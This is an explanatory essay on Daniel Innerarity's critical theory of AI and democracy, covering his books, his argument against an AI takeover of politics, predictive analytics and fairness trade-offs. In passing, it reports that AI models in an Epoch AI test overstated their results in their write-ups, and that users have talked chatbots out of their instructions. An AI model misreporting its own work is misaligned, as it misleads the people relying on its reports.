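# Daniel Innerarity's critical theory of artificial intelligence and democracy

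## Who Innerarity is and what he means by a critical theory of AI

Daniel Innerarity, born in Bilbao in 1959, is a Spanish political philosopher who writes about how democracies can govern societies that nobody fully understands. Since 2020, much of his work has been about artificial intelligence. He asks what remains of self-government when public bodies hand more and more of their decisions to algorithms. He gives his fullest answer in his book *Una teoría crítica de la inteligencia artificial* ("A critical theory of artificial intelligence", 2025).

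According to the *Biografía de Daniel Innerarity* on his website, he is professor of political and social philosophy and a researcher at the University of the Basque Country, on a position from the Basque science foundation Ikerbasque. He also directs the Institute for Democratic Governance (Globernance) in San Sebastián and has held the chair in artificial intelligence and democracy at the European University Institute in Florence. After a doctorate in philosophy, he studied in Germany on a Humboldt fellowship, and German social theory still influences his books. He won Spain's National Prize for Literature in the essay category in 2003 and its National Research Prize in the Humanities in 2022, and he writes regularly for *El País* and *La Vanguardia*. He came to AI from democratic theory, with no background in computing.

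### The earlier books

Four of the books behind his work on AI share a concern with how little a government can know. The first is *El futuro y sus enemigos* (2009). In the English edition, *The Future and Its Enemies*, Innerarity (2012) argues that democracies cope badly with radical uncertainty and so make no policy for the long term. He thinks social systems are too entangled for anyone to predict them well, so politics should spend less effort on predicting the future and more on deciding what to do. He still holds this view. In his newest book, *El futuro de la democracia* (2026), he writes that the future of democracy does not, strictly speaking, exist, because democracy leaves the future in the hands of people who are themselves hard to predict. He sees a danger in decisions made now that nobody can undo later.

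In *Una teoría de la democracia compleja*, Innerarity (2020) claimed that the most promising way to renew democracies is to make them more complex. Although many voters already find politics impenetrable, he argues that a society of many interdependent parts needs institutions that can take account of them all. Populists who claim to speak for one united people ignore this complexity, as do technocrats who claim to have the one correct answer. He calls the alternative "complex democracy".

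*Pandemocracia* (2020) applied the idea to the coronavirus crisis, when governments had to act while experts were still uncertain, so experts could inform the decisions but could not make them. *La sociedad del desconocimiento* ("The society of not-knowing", 2022) extended the point beyond emergencies, arguing that governments routinely work with incomplete knowledge. Innerarity returned to this view in an interview about the AI book, UOC's *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, where he described the world's problems as largely problems of ignorance, more than of leadership or good will.

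Innerarity's view of AI is partly predictable from those books. He has argued for years that governments should do without the kind of certainty that AI systems offer by forecasting behaviour and computing the best option.

### The turn to AI

He published two articles on the subject in 2020. He wrote one of them, *Truth in algorithmic democracies* (Innerarity and Colomina, 2020), with Carme Colomina, a specialist in disinformation at the Barcelona think tank CIDOB. They start from post-truth and the fact that public debate now takes place on privately owned platforms, but argue that the real existential challenge to democracy lies in datafication (the conversion of social life into data) and algorithmic governance (public decision-making that algorithms carry out wholly or in part).

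The other article, "El impacto de la inteligencia artificial en la democracia", appeared in the *Revista de las Cortes Generales*, the journal of the Spanish parliament. Its main contribution was to make AI a topic in its own right for democratic theory. Earlier worries about digital technology and democracy were mostly about what citizens read and believe. AI also raises the question of who or what makes the decisions after citizens have debated. Constitutional lawyers have cited the article, for example in *The artificial intelligence and the end of the Constitutional rule of law*.

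The chair in Florence, which the European University Institute set up with Globernance and the Spanish government's secretariat for digitalisation and AI, gave him the means to pursue that question. The institute dates the programme to 2021–2025 and lists its funders as the Spanish economics ministry and NextGenerationEU, the European Union's recovery fund. The chair's statement of purpose already contains the programme of the later book: a "critical theory of automatic reason", and a political philosophy of AI that neither engineering nor ethical codes could supply. It also includes a point Innerarity often repeats, that enthusiasts and alarmists about AI both wrongly believe technology can replace politics, and differ only on whether to welcome this. While holding the chair, he also wrote a report on AI and democracy, which UNESCO had commissioned to support its recommendation on the ethics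 of AI.

### The 2025 book

Innerarity wrote most of *Una teoría crítica* during his four years in the chair and finished it in November 2024 at the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, on whose council he sits. The institute matters to the title because it was the home of the Frankfurt School, the circle around Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno that gave "critical theory" its modern sense. Innerarity worked in Adorno's former office and says he often wondered there what critical theory Adorno would have written had he seen today's AI.

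The book has fourteen chapters in three parts, and each part has "algorithmic reason" in its title, Innerarity's name for the way of thinking that treats social reality as something to be calculated. The first part is theoretical and covers what sort of intelligence AI has, whether a machine can be creative, what data represent and leave out, and the limits of prediction. The second, which he calls a pragmatics, deals with the technology in use: automation, relations between people and machines, and transparency. The third is political philosophy, with chapters on control, governance, preferences, justice and parliament. Its last chapter argues that AI cannot take over political decision-making, a claim Innerarity (2024) had already defended in *The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy*.

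In the conclusion, Innerarity introduces the term "digital hysteria" for inflated hopes about digital technology mixed with panic out of proportion to the facts. He told his UOC interviewer that he meant the book as an anti-anxiety drug.

### What "critical theory" means here

Innerarity sees three possible responses to the transfer of decisions to machines. People can pause the technology, bind it with ethical codes, or examine it politically. He thinks a pause is unworkable and ethical codes are too weak, so he chooses the third. For him, criticism means going beyond appeals for responsible AI to examine the structural conditions that allow people to use a technology well or prevent them from doing so.

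Innerarity gives the example of a search engine that is fully transparent and discriminates against nobody. The private company running it would not be violating a code of ethics, but it would still have power over much of the public's access to information, however well it behaved. A critical theorist asks how this arrangement came about and whether another is possible. Innerarity borrows Horkheimer's summary of this attitude, that it does not have to be this way.

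Older critical theorists looked for ideology, by which they meant beliefs that hide how power works and make an arrangement seem natural. Innerarity asks what the ideology of the digital age might be, and his answer departs from the usual suspicion of the technology companies. He finds it in thoughtlessness (*irreflexividad*) more than in deliberate concealment. People stop asking what kind of rationality an algorithm embodies, or they assume that no other kind is available, or that there is only one thing to do with it. Even ordinary vocabulary encourages this, in his view. To speak of the "impact" or "disruption" of a technology is to picture it arriving from outside like a meteorite, when digitalisation reflects changes already under way in society. (His own article of 2020 had "impact" in its title, so he seems to have changed his mind about the word.)

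Innerarity plays down concealment, though he devotes a section of the book to intentional opacity, acknowledges that firms keep their systems secret for commercial reasons, and insists that big data matters because of the commercial and organisational power it has gathered. He offers the low ranking of concealment as his own judgement and does not try to prove it. The best support for it comes from *El futuro de la democracia*, where he distinguishes democracy's villains from its ills. He argues that people prefer a culprit to a structural explanation, so when they discuss digital threats to democracy they focus on election interference and overlook the poor quality of everyday public information. In his view, if bad people in office can do great harm, the institutions were badly designed. Applied to AI, this means that exposing a company's secrets would leave most of the problem unsolved,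 because the officials who buy its system and the citizens who live under it would still treat the output as the natural way to settle the matter. That is plausible for a welfare office that adopts a scoring tool to save money. It is less convincing where a firm hides a defect it knows about, since the concealment then prevents others from thinking about the defect at all.

Innerarity adds a condition that Horkheimer and Adorno did not stress in this form. Criticism must respect the complexity of what it criticises, and critics should work alongside the technology's development and in conversation with the people who build it. He denies that philosophers and social scientists are intruders, because even an expert who sees only the engineering knows the technology less well than someone who also sees the institutions around it. He still held this view in October 2026, when *Innerarity pide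 que las disciplinas cooperen* (Diario de Navarra, 2026) quoted him calling the division between sciences and humanities "diabolical". His theory is therefore milder than its Frankfurt School origins suggest. The opening pages of Horkheimer and Adorno's *Dialectic of Enlightenment* treat the wish to make the world calculable as a root of domination. Innerarity quotes them on calculability, but he wants to keep the benefits of calculation and find the right place for it.

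### Continuity and break with bureaucracy

The reason for this mildness is partly historical. Innerarity thinks government shaped computing before computing shaped government, whereas many critics present algorithmic government as an alien logic that has invaded politics. He relies on the historian Jon Agar, who traced the origins of the computer to public administration. Any community too large to take in at a glance needs records, categories and fixed procedures. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes called the state an automaton and an artificial man, and he also described reasoning as computation. The philosopher John Haugeland named him the grandfather of AI for these two ideas together. Between 1820 and 1840, European states began to count and classify their populations intensively, in what the philosopher Ian Hacking called an avalanche of printed numbers. Max Weber, the German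 sociologist of bureaucracy, later saw the modern office as shaped by the same drive to rationalise as the factory.

Innerarity uses this history in *Defensa y crítica de la gobernanza algorítmica* (2024) to answer the complaint that algorithms are inhuman. Administrators adopted standard procedures in order to reduce the human element. Theodore Porter, a historian of statistics, used the phrase "cult of impersonality" to describe how people who do not trust officials' judgement ask for rules that give the same result whoever applies them. Such rules protect applicants from officials' prejudice and officials from applicants' suspicion. But Innerarity accepts that the known pathologies of bureaucracy reappear in automated decisions, including people's readiness to believe a result because a procedure produced it. He made the same case for an international readership in *Governance of Algorithms*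 (2025).

He also maintains that there has been a break with the past, and gives two arguments of unequal strength. The first is that old statistics were slow, expensive and based on samples, while digital systems record whole populations cheaply, in a form that others can store, link and recombine. He calls this a change in kind, though a sceptic could fairly call it a very large change in degree. The second argument is about who decides. A ministry that uses a calculating machine still makes its own decisions. With the present wave of automation, Innerarity writes, the logic of the instrument partly gives way to a logic of replacement, in which people give up deciding and machines decide for themselves.

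The replacement argument is incomplete on its own. A clerk who applied a benefits rule in 1950 wasn't deciding much either, since the rule was meant to reduce the clerk's discretion. But a legislature or minister had written that rule and could answer for it. Nobody wrote the rule that a machine-learning system ends up applying, because the system adjusts how it processes cases during training. Innerarity makes this point briefly when he argues that representative democracy depends on a chain of responsibility from each decision back to the people, and that the links are harder to find in systems that learn. In the UOC interview he adds that one could at least ask a bureaucrat for reasons, whether or not an answer came. The break with bureaucracy is therefore clearest for machine learning. It is much weaker for the many public systems that only execute rules written by officials, which are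 better seen as a continuation of bureaucracy.

In the book, he hedges the thesis by saying that people renounce decisions only "to a certain extent", and he leaves that extent for later analysis. He is less careful in conversation. When the interviewer suggested that algorithmic governance was not yet fully part of politics and that he might be describing events before they happened, he answered that it was coming and was "unstoppable". This is hard to reconcile with a theory whose motto is that things could be otherwise. Perhaps he means that algorithms will certainly spread but the terms of their use are open, which would be consistent. But governments also choose that spread through individual procurement contracts.

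### Reception

The manuscript won the third Eugenio Trías Essay Prize, worth 8,000 euros, in November 2024. According to *Daniel Innerarity wins the Eugenio Trías essay prize*, from America Reads Spanish, the jury led by the philosopher Victoria Camps praised it as "an original and reliable contribution on a highly topical subject" that avoided catastrophism and examined how far AI conditions democracy, political decisions and communication. The prize is a limited guide to how independent readers see the book, because Innerarity's publisher, Galaxia Gutenberg, awards it jointly with a research centre at Pompeu Fabra University.

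The main academic review, Urteaga's *Reseña de Innerarity* (2026) in the journal *Athenea Digital*, is favourable. Urteaga goes through the book chapter by chapter and calls it rigorous, lucid, indispensable, and free of both technophobia and technophilia. He means it as praise when he says the book raises more questions than it categorically answers. He objects to none of its arguments. He teaches at the University of the Basque Country, Innerarity's own university.

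Abroad, the book is known mostly through interviews. Silverio (2025) interviewed Innerarity for the Spanish magazine *Ethic*, and a Brazilian site published the conversation in Portuguese within days. No translation of the book seems to exist yet. The list of English books on his website ends with *A Theory of Complex Democracy* (2024), so English readers know his views on AI from articles and reports.

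As of December 2026, there appears to be no substantial published criticism of the book in any language. This is not evidence of agreement, because many of the people best placed to dispute his account of what machines can do write in English and have probably not read it.

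## Whether AI is intelligent and whether it could take over politics

In *La inteligencia de la inteligencia artificial*, Innerarity (2020) asked whether artificial intelligence deserves to be called intelligent and which properties of human intelligence it had not yet imitated. He recalled a dispute in the 1960s between researchers who wanted to build machines that would replace human thinkers and others who wanted machines that would extend them, but he had little interest in taking a side. The technology mattered to him because it forces people to say what they mean by knowledge, and he thought people could not identify a machine's limits without first working out what is specific to human intelligence.

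### What people have and machines lack

In the 2025 book Innerarity lists seven things specific to human knowledge: common sense, reflexivity, implicit knowledge, inexactness, learning, economy and bodily intelligence.

When asked in the UOC interview for a single difference between human and artificial intelligence, Innerarity chose common sense. He described it as the ability to grasp context and fill gaps in incomplete information. Machines lack it, he said, and "everything has to be spelled out for them". His example was a Dutch benefits algorithm. Migrants who knew little Dutch had made a mistake, and the algorithm treated it as fraud. He thought a human would have understood at once.

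Reflexivity is the ability to step back from what one is doing and ask whether it makes sense. Innerarity told Silverio that people do not reflect all the time, but that without reflection they would lose their capacity to innovate. Implicit knowledge is what people know without being able to state it, such as how to tell from a colleague's tone that a meeting is going badly. Inexactness is listed as a strength because people can work with an idea like "a reasonable delay" without defining it.

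Innerarity uses the common example of a child who can recognise a cat after seeing only two images, while a machine needs an enormous number. In his 2023 paper, he gives an evolutionary reason for this ability to learn from little. For most of history, people had to survive on scarce information, so they became good at making decisions without much of it. He adds that many human biases are similar shortcuts and have a useful side. People also learn through their bodies, and find out what "heavy" or "hot" means partly by lifting and touching things.

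Much of this list predates the systems Innerarity applies it to. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made most of these points in the 1960s and 1970s, against researchers whose programs did run on hand-written rules.

### Cooperation instead of substitution

Innerarity concludes that human and artificial intelligence suit different problems. Machines decide very well, he told Silverio, when data are plentiful, ambiguity is low, and input and output are clear. People do better with what he calls "wild" problems, where data are few and several solutions are possible. Urteaga reports the same view from the book, that the two are more complementary than competitive. If people divide tasks well between themselves and machines, Innerarity expects an "ecosystem" of both that benefits humans, with less drudgery and a fairer distribution of work.

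His division of tasks between humans and machines is not always careful. In the same interview, he assigns "inductive" tasks to humans and says machines help little with them. But machine learning consists of induction, the inference of general patterns from examples.

In *Moratoire artificiel*, a column for the French magazine *Esprit*, Innerarity (2023) conceded that ChatGPT had surprised everyone by how well it simulated human abilities, but called it less extraordinary than it seemed. He argued that people have always invented tools that do some things better than they can, and that losing to computers at chess and Go was no catastrophe. He left this passage out when he reused most of the column in the book's introduction, where he writes of an AI that is "not yet general" and argues that it need not surpass people to cause them problems. That argument is easier to defend than the comparison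 with chess, which was weak even in 2023, since a chess program only plays chess, while one language model can draft a contract and write software.

### The argument of the 2023 paper

*The epistemic impossibility of an artificial intelligence take-over of democracy* is a five-page paper that applies this comparison to politics. Innerarity begins with an assumption that he thinks the people who fear rule by AI share with those who hope for it: that only better data and more computing power stand in the way. He wants to show an epistemic limit, meaning something AI is unable to do, whatever anyone thinks it ought to do. The argument can be set out in five steps:

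1. Political decisions, in the strict sense, are ambiguous, uncertain and contingent. People dispute the aims, the evidence does not settle the matter, and things could always be arranged otherwise.
2. Algorithms need defined problems and clear categories. They connect inputs to outputs by "if… then" rules, and even when they handle probabilities they end in a binary answer.
3. So algorithms cannot work out what is relevant in a situation that nobody has defined for them, or ask whether someone has posed the wrong problem.
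4. This limit lies in the nature of the technology, "whatever its evolutionary state", and further development will not remove it.
5. People take context into account and decide fairly well on poor information. Democratic habits such as tolerating criticism and reviewing agreements protect them further against error.

He concludes that machines could take over politics only as "an inappropriate substitution", which would produce bad decisions on the central questions.

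This claim is weaker than the title suggests. Innerarity uses "epistemically impossible" to mean that machines cannot take over politics by making better decisions than people. A government might still hand over its decisions to machines, and would then govern worse. His thesis therefore partly compares how well people and machines decide, so evidence can count against it, even though he presents it as a matter of principle.

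The third step relies on the frame problem, which the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The original problem was that programmers who represent the world in logical sentences have to state everything that each action leaves unchanged, and the list never ends. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Innerarity cites, widened it into a question about relevance. Dennett imagined a robot that must fetch its battery from a room where a bomb is about to go off. One version has the information that the bomb is on the same trolley as the battery, but it pulls the trolley out without working out that the bomb will come too. An improved version considers every consequence of its plan, and when the bomb explodes it is still deducing trivialities that a person would never think about, such as that the walls will keep their colour. Innerarity holds that politics, unlike administration,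 exists to deal with situations nobody foresaw, so a system that cannot tell what matters in a new situation would fail where politics is most needed.

### How the premises hold up in 2026

The journal received the paper on 4 July 2022, almost five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its description of AI fits earlier software and the many public systems that still apply fixed rules. Pedwell (2024) describes the Cyc project, which began in 1984 as an attempt to codify human common sense by turning implicit knowledge into explicit statements. People did have to spell everything out for Cyc, but language models learn from text a great deal that nobody ever wrote down as a rule. Innerarity acknowledges in the book's introduction that learning systems do not follow preprogrammed rules, which is hard to reconcile with the "if… then" premise. Yet the last chapter keeps the paper's section headings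 almost word for word.

The point about binary logic confuses how computers store information with what they can represent. Computers do store everything as zeros and ones, but these can encode a discussion of ambiguity, as they do in digital copies of Innerarity's own paper on the subject. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible next words, and it can describe a dispute as unresolved. Parliaments also vote for or against, so ending in a yes or no does not distinguish machines from them.

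Recent results count against his claim that machines need everything spelled out. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested AI agents on real paid freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Freelance briefs usually leave a lot unsaid, so an agent that could not fill gaps would be unlikely to complete two in five projects to a professional standard. People keep an advantage, since the agent still falls short on more than half. But such a large rise in thirteen months suggests that the earlier failures were not due to the nature of the technology.

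*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports a result more favourable to Innerarity. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method of training AI as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. The result supports Innerarity's view that people are better at creative work. It fits his dividing line less well, because the goal was fixed and progress was measurable, conditions in which he expects machines to excel.

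The cat example also needs qualifying. Children learn from far less data than machines, but a child who sees those two pictures has already spent years looking at things, and a trained model can also learn a new category from a handful of examples. The child still needs less prior experience than the model, but that difference matters little to a ministry that buys a finished system.

None of these tests involved politics. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) came closer in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Their language model read the written opinions of small groups in Britain on contested public questions, drafted a statement for each group, and revised it after members criticised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards. A language model can therefore help with vague and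 conflicting opinions, which is hard to explain on Innerarity's premises. However, the participants still supplied the opinions and judged the drafts, which is close to the cooperation he recommends.

The claim about the nature of the technology is therefore the weakest of the five steps. Innerarity has wavered on it. In 2020 he wrote of properties that AI had "not yet" imitated, and even in the 2023 paper he says only that no mechanism "currently" frees people from having to decide.

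One of Innerarity's replies is that fluent output is not understanding. The sociologist Esposito argues in *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* that systems like ChatGPT take part in communication without understanding any content, and that users create the information from what the systems produce. This may well be right, but it does not support the thesis of Innerarity's paper, which concerns bad decisions. If a system without understanding made good decisions, there would have to be some other reason to object to its lack of understanding.

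Innerarity could answer more effectively that a freelance project comes with a client who knows what the work is for, whereas in politics people disagree about the purpose itself. He writes that politics appears when people have learned all they can, consulted the experts, used every available technique of data analysis, and still do not clearly see what to do. Progress in AI does not refute this claim, because it is about political questions rather than machines. But if a question has no correct answer, people cannot be better than machines at finding it, so the argument can no longer rely on the premise that humans decide better. Most real decisions involve some questions that have a correct answer and some that do not. A model may well estimate better than a minister how much a bypass would cut traffic. It could also offer an opinion on whether quieter streets are worth the loss of a wood,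 as anyone could, but that opinion would not be a finding.

### Technocracy and the two promises

Innerarity had already made a similar case against rule by experts. He sees algorithmic governance as a new attempt to introduce the secure, indisputable criteria that experts once represented and that pluralist democracies refused to accept. In his 2024 article for CIDOB's journal, he attributes its appeal to two promises.

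The promise of objectivity is that decisions will depend less on officials' prejudices, and that governments will be able to measure what their policies achieve instead of arguing about them from ideology. Innerarity cites the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 remark that mere eloquence could not seduce a computer, which is no longer true, since users have often talked chatbots out of their instructions. The promise of subjectivity is that governments will be able to learn what each person wants from data on everyday behaviour, and tailor health care, transport or energy to the individual. Innerarity thinks both would benefit democracy within limits. He accepts that AI is useful for allocating resources, analysing large data sets, making up for a shortage of experts, forecasting scenarios, handling repetitive procedures and summarising varied information.

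In his view, both promises fail when someone has to choose the goal. His example is the system that assigns pupils to schools in New York. It can satisfy as many families' individual preferences as possible or aim for a balanced social mix in each school. There are good reasons for either, and for various compromises. An algorithm can carry out whichever policy the city chooses, but the choice calls for a debate that includes the people affected. Knowing more about each family's wishes would not settle the choice, because people also disagree about how much those wishes should count.

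Innerarity supports the point with a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, which he takes to mean that nobody can computerise the decision about what to computerise. This reads too much into the remark, which was about a result in mathematical logic concerning questions that no general procedure can answer. That result has no bearing on how a city should run its schools, and the New York example is convincing without it.

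Innerarity also finds technocracy in the everyday remark that it does not matter whether the left or the right governs as long as they manage things well. Parties exist partly because people disagree about what counts as managing well. He suspects that people who make the remark often want to be rid of politics, not only of ideology. But he overstates the separation of ends from means when he writes that algorithms help little in setting goals. A language model can set out the case for mixed schools or propose a compromise that nobody had considered. Near the end of the article he accepts that ends and means affect each other, so his position could allow a machine to contribute to the debate about goals, as an expert may, without giving it the authority to settle that debate.

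### Popular authorisation

Innerarity's argument about authority is separate from his claims about the limits of machines. Even if algorithms could control the whole decision process, he writes in the 2023 paper, a democracy's ultimate legitimacy would come from popular authorisation of its decisions rather than from how good they are. In the 2024 article he calls the final argument for democracy "decisional" and not epistemic, because citizens hold the power to decide, however well or badly they use it. This would apply equally to a committee of economists who never made a mistake. No test of AI's abilities could refute the argument, and he could have rested his case on it from the start without losing anything.

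Innerarity still thinks democracies usually decide better than their rivals. In the UOC interview, he credits Spinoza with the idea that people are unlikely to keep making the same mistakes unanimously, and says that opposition and free criticism make this even less likely. But he treats better decisions as an extra advantage of democracy. He is less clear about this in the 2023 paper, where he also describes democratic concerns as "first and foremost" strategies against error. If preventing error were their only value, a machine that made fewer mistakes would have a claim to govern.

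The argument from authorisation will not persuade people who care only about results, and Innerarity knows that such people are not rare. He told his interviewer that he was surprised to meet well-educated democrats who had begun to find the Chinese model "not so bad after all". He answers that academics must make a more appealing case for democratic procedures, and that governments must also deliver better results. By calling for better results, he concedes a good deal to the people he is arguing against.

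Citizens might also vote to let an AI system govern. Innerarity says that algorithmic governance can be democratic only when the people have expressly authorised its goals and procedures in a political act, and a referendum would seem to qualify. But he also requires that everything in a democracy stay open to question, and that citizens be able to supervise or control algorithmic decisions in some way. On that reading, a people that voted away its power to reverse the decision would no longer govern itself, even though it had authorised the system. The argument then rules out an irrevocable takeover, however capable the system, but allows very extensive use that voters can undo. In practice, voters might be unable to undo it if officials no longer knew how to do the work without the system.

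## Prediction, bias and citizens' preferences

Public bodies mostly use algorithms to estimate what people will probably do, a more modest job than governing. A tax office wants to know which returns to check, and a parole board wants to know which prisoners are likely to reoffend. Specialists call this predictive analytics. In *Predicting the past*, Innerarity (2023) argued that its forecasts are both right too often and wrong too often. He kept both phrases as headings in the 2025 book.

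### Too right and too wrong

A forecast is right too often, in Innerarity's sense, when it helps to produce what it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. If software sends extra patrols to a district, officers will record more offences there, and the new records will seem to confirm the software's forecast. A forecast can also prove wrong because of its own influence, as when a warning leads people to prevent the event. Innerarity adds that it is hard to know the effect beforehand, since a gloomy forecast may spur people to change or discourage them completely. A record of accurate forecasts is therefore difficult to interpret. The tool may have detected a real pattern, or officials may have acted on its forecasts so consistently that they were almost bound to come true.

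Innerarity thinks forecasts are wrong too often because the systems behind them look for regularities and assume a stable world. Few people notice the failures, because a surprising success impresses the public and attracts money, while nobody pays to publicise a correlation that came to nothing. He says everyone cites the detection of swine flu in 2009 from internet searches, before the health authorities had announced it. This example supports his point about unnoticed failures more than he realised. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that Google's flu tracker, the best-known system of this kind, had missed the 2009 outbreak completely, because swine flu arrived in spring and the tracker had partly learned to detect winter rather than flu.

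### What forecasts leave out

Innerarity traces these faults to four omissions, one of which is the individual who fits no class. He argues that however much data a company holds, it identifies types of people and never quite the individual person. He takes his examples from a 2016 report by the US Federal Trade Commission. One company cut a customer's credit limit because other people who used the same shops had a poor record of repayment. Others marked down customers who had seen a marriage counsellor, since they might divorce. But he accepts that nobody can avoid grouping people. In *Justicia algorítmica y autodeterminación deliberativa* (Innerarity, 2023), he points out that an employer who thought every applicant was completely different from the others would have no basis for hiring anyone. So his complaint can only be about which groupings an institution uses and whether people can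 contest them.

Forecasts also miss sudden breaks, because training data always come from the past, a small initial difference in a complex system can grow into a crisis, and people change their minds. Innerarity quotes the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster, who mocked professional futurists for imagining a world in which only the quantities change, with more cars, wider highways and bigger bombs. Innerarity grants that extrapolation works well for natural disasters, consumption, credit and disease. Credit is an odd inclusion, since his worst examples of misjudged individuals involve lenders.

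Third, Innerarity distinguishes propensity from cause. A propensity is the probability that someone in a given category will behave in a certain way. Criminal courts ask whether the defendant committed a particular act, whereas a preventive system acts on what similar people tend to do. He thinks the presumption of innocence depends on this distinction. He also points out that a preventive measure removes the evidence that could show it was mistaken. If the police stop someone from entering a stadium, nobody learns whether that person would have caused trouble. The distinction matters less when a forecast benefits people, as when a health service offers flu vaccines to a high-risk group, because nobody is accused of anything.

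The last omission is that a democracy's future is open. Political arrangements could always be different, so citizens can ask what future they want. Innerarity fears that constant forecasting trains them to ask only what will happen. He even writes that predictive algorithms continue the tradition of fortune-telling, not that of administrative statistics. This contradicts his own book, which treats big data as part of the long history of state statistics.

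Innerarity (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, his report for UNESCO, calls predictive algorithms "very conservative". They work on the assumption that people will go on as before, so decisions that rely on them tend to prolong existing inequalities. The sociologist Akos Rona-Tas (2020) took a similar view in his address *Predicting the Future*, describing algorithms that mechanically project the past onto the future and so leave out human agency. But two of his other points weaken Innerarity's conclusion. First, he reported that psychologists have found algorithms better than human judgement at predicting individual behaviour. A parole board without software still has only the prisoner's past to go on, and will probably interpret it less accurately. Second, he observed that people predict the future in order to change it. A council that learns which pupils are likely to leave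 school early can use the forecast either to write them off or to hire tutors for them.

Innerarity's charge that predictive analytics is deterministic needs a similar correction. A person with a 70% risk of offending may still not offend. Officials introduce the determinism when they treat everyone above a threshold as a future offender. Innerarity partly concedes this when he says that uncritical use makes the faults of predictive analytics worse.

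### Data and the claim to know people better than they know themselves

In the book, Innerarity criticises a "myth of quantity", the belief among some enthusiasts that enough data makes theories unnecessary because the patterns will be plain to see. He pairs it with a "myth of neutrality". In the UNESCO report, he argues that somebody has to decide what to record, and that the information a government holds influences which problems it notices. Police databases, for example, contain arrests and convictions, so a system that learns from them estimates whom the police will arrest and the courts convict, which is not quite the same as who will commit a crime.

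Accurate data still need interpretation. Innerarity borrows an example from Meredith Broussard, who writes about computing, in which a program calculates the survival chances of the *Titanic*'s passengers. First-class passengers survived more often, so an insurer could conclude that they should pay lower premiums. The calculation would be sound, but poorer passengers would then pay more because the ship had protected them less.

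He also sees data as a source of power. The UNESCO report divides people into those who generate data, those who can store them, and the smallest and most privileged group, who know how to exploit them. This division is fair but incomplete, because outsiders can also use data against institutions. For example, journalists needed the records of thousands of defendants to show that a risk tool used in American courts made different errors for black and white people.

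In *Homo Deus* (2016), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that an algorithm that monitors people closely enough could know them better than they know themselves. He says elections would then become obsolete, because Google could represent people's political opinions better than they can. Part of his evidence is a 2015 study in which Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell had a computer model judge volunteers' personalities from their Facebook likes. With ten likes the model did better than the volunteers' colleagues, and with 300 it did better than their spouses. But the researchers scored these judgements by how closely they matched the volunteers' own answers to a questionnaire, which assumes that people know themselves. Another result comes closer to supporting Harari's claim, because the model's ratings predicted some life outcomes better than the volunteers' self-ratings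 did.

Innerarity rejects this kind of claim on two grounds. The first is that a record of behaviour does not capture people's ability to change. He quotes the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who places a "radical unpredictability" at the core of human identity. This argument is not enough to answer Harari, because people often predict their own behaviour poorly, and a model that is far from perfect can still do better.

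The second ground is authority. "What people want depends on what they say they want", he told the UOC interviewer. A model may correctly predict that a smoker who resolves to give up will fail, but it does not follow that she wants to smoke, or that a government should count her as a supporter of cheaper cigarettes. This reply would hold even if the technology did everything Harari expects of it.

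### Bias and the choice between standards of fairness

In his article on algorithmic justice, Innerarity says that people's judgments about bias are themselves biased. Many believe that only algorithms are prejudiced and that adding more humans will solve the problem. There is also an opposite tendency to accept discrimination more readily when a machine is responsible. Human officials get tired, forget things and follow their group, and an algorithm is sometimes easier to correct than a prejudice. He quotes the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai, who say the real choice is between digital algorithms and human ones.

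Innerarity argues that no algorithm could work without bias, because a system that learns has to start from some assumptions about the world. For him, the important question is whether anyone notices the bias and can correct it. He mixes two meanings of "bias" here. Every learning system needs assumptions to generalise, but that does not mean every system must treat one group of people worse than another.

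A better argument for the difficulty of fairness is arithmetical, because a risk score can be fair by one measure and unfair by another at the same time. Innerarity discusses COMPAS, a tool examined by journalists that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. Its defenders called it fair because people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Its critics answered that black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white ones to have received a high score.

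In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 people, with 50 true cases in A and 20 in B. In each group, a tool finds 80% of the true cases, and 80% of the people it flags are true cases.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 50 | 20 |
| True cases the tool flags | 40 | 16 |
| Other people the tool flags | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flagged people who are true cases | 80% | 80% |
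| False-positive rate | 10 of 50, or 20% | 4 of 80, or 5% |

The false-positive rate is the share of people who are not true cases but whom the tool flags anyway. An innocent member of group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group B, although the tool is equally good at finding true cases in both groups and its warnings are equally reliable. If *p* is the share of true cases in a group, *s* the share of them the tool finds, and *v* the share of its warnings that are correct, then

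false-positive rate = *s* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

With *s* and *v* both fixed at 80%, only *p* can vary, and the rate has to differ wherever *p* does.

A government could make the rates equal by flagging 12 more innocent people in group B. This would raise the rate there to 20%, but half of the warnings in that group would then be false. It could instead lower group A's rate to 5%, but if warnings there had to remain 80% reliable, the tool could find only 10 of the 50 true cases. Innerarity gives a harsher example. Men reoffend more often than women, so an official determined to equalise the effect of risk scores on the two sexes would have to keep women in prison longer.

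Mathematicians can work out these trade-offs, but which one to accept depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. A false alarm is a grave injustice if it sends someone to prison, but it does little harm if it gets them a tutor, and then missing someone may be worse. People also disagree about whether fairness means equal treatment or equal results, and Innerarity concludes that settling the matter is a political task. Even once it is settled, no formula explains why group A has more true cases to begin with. He complains that authorities register such differences without asking where they come from or doing anything about them.

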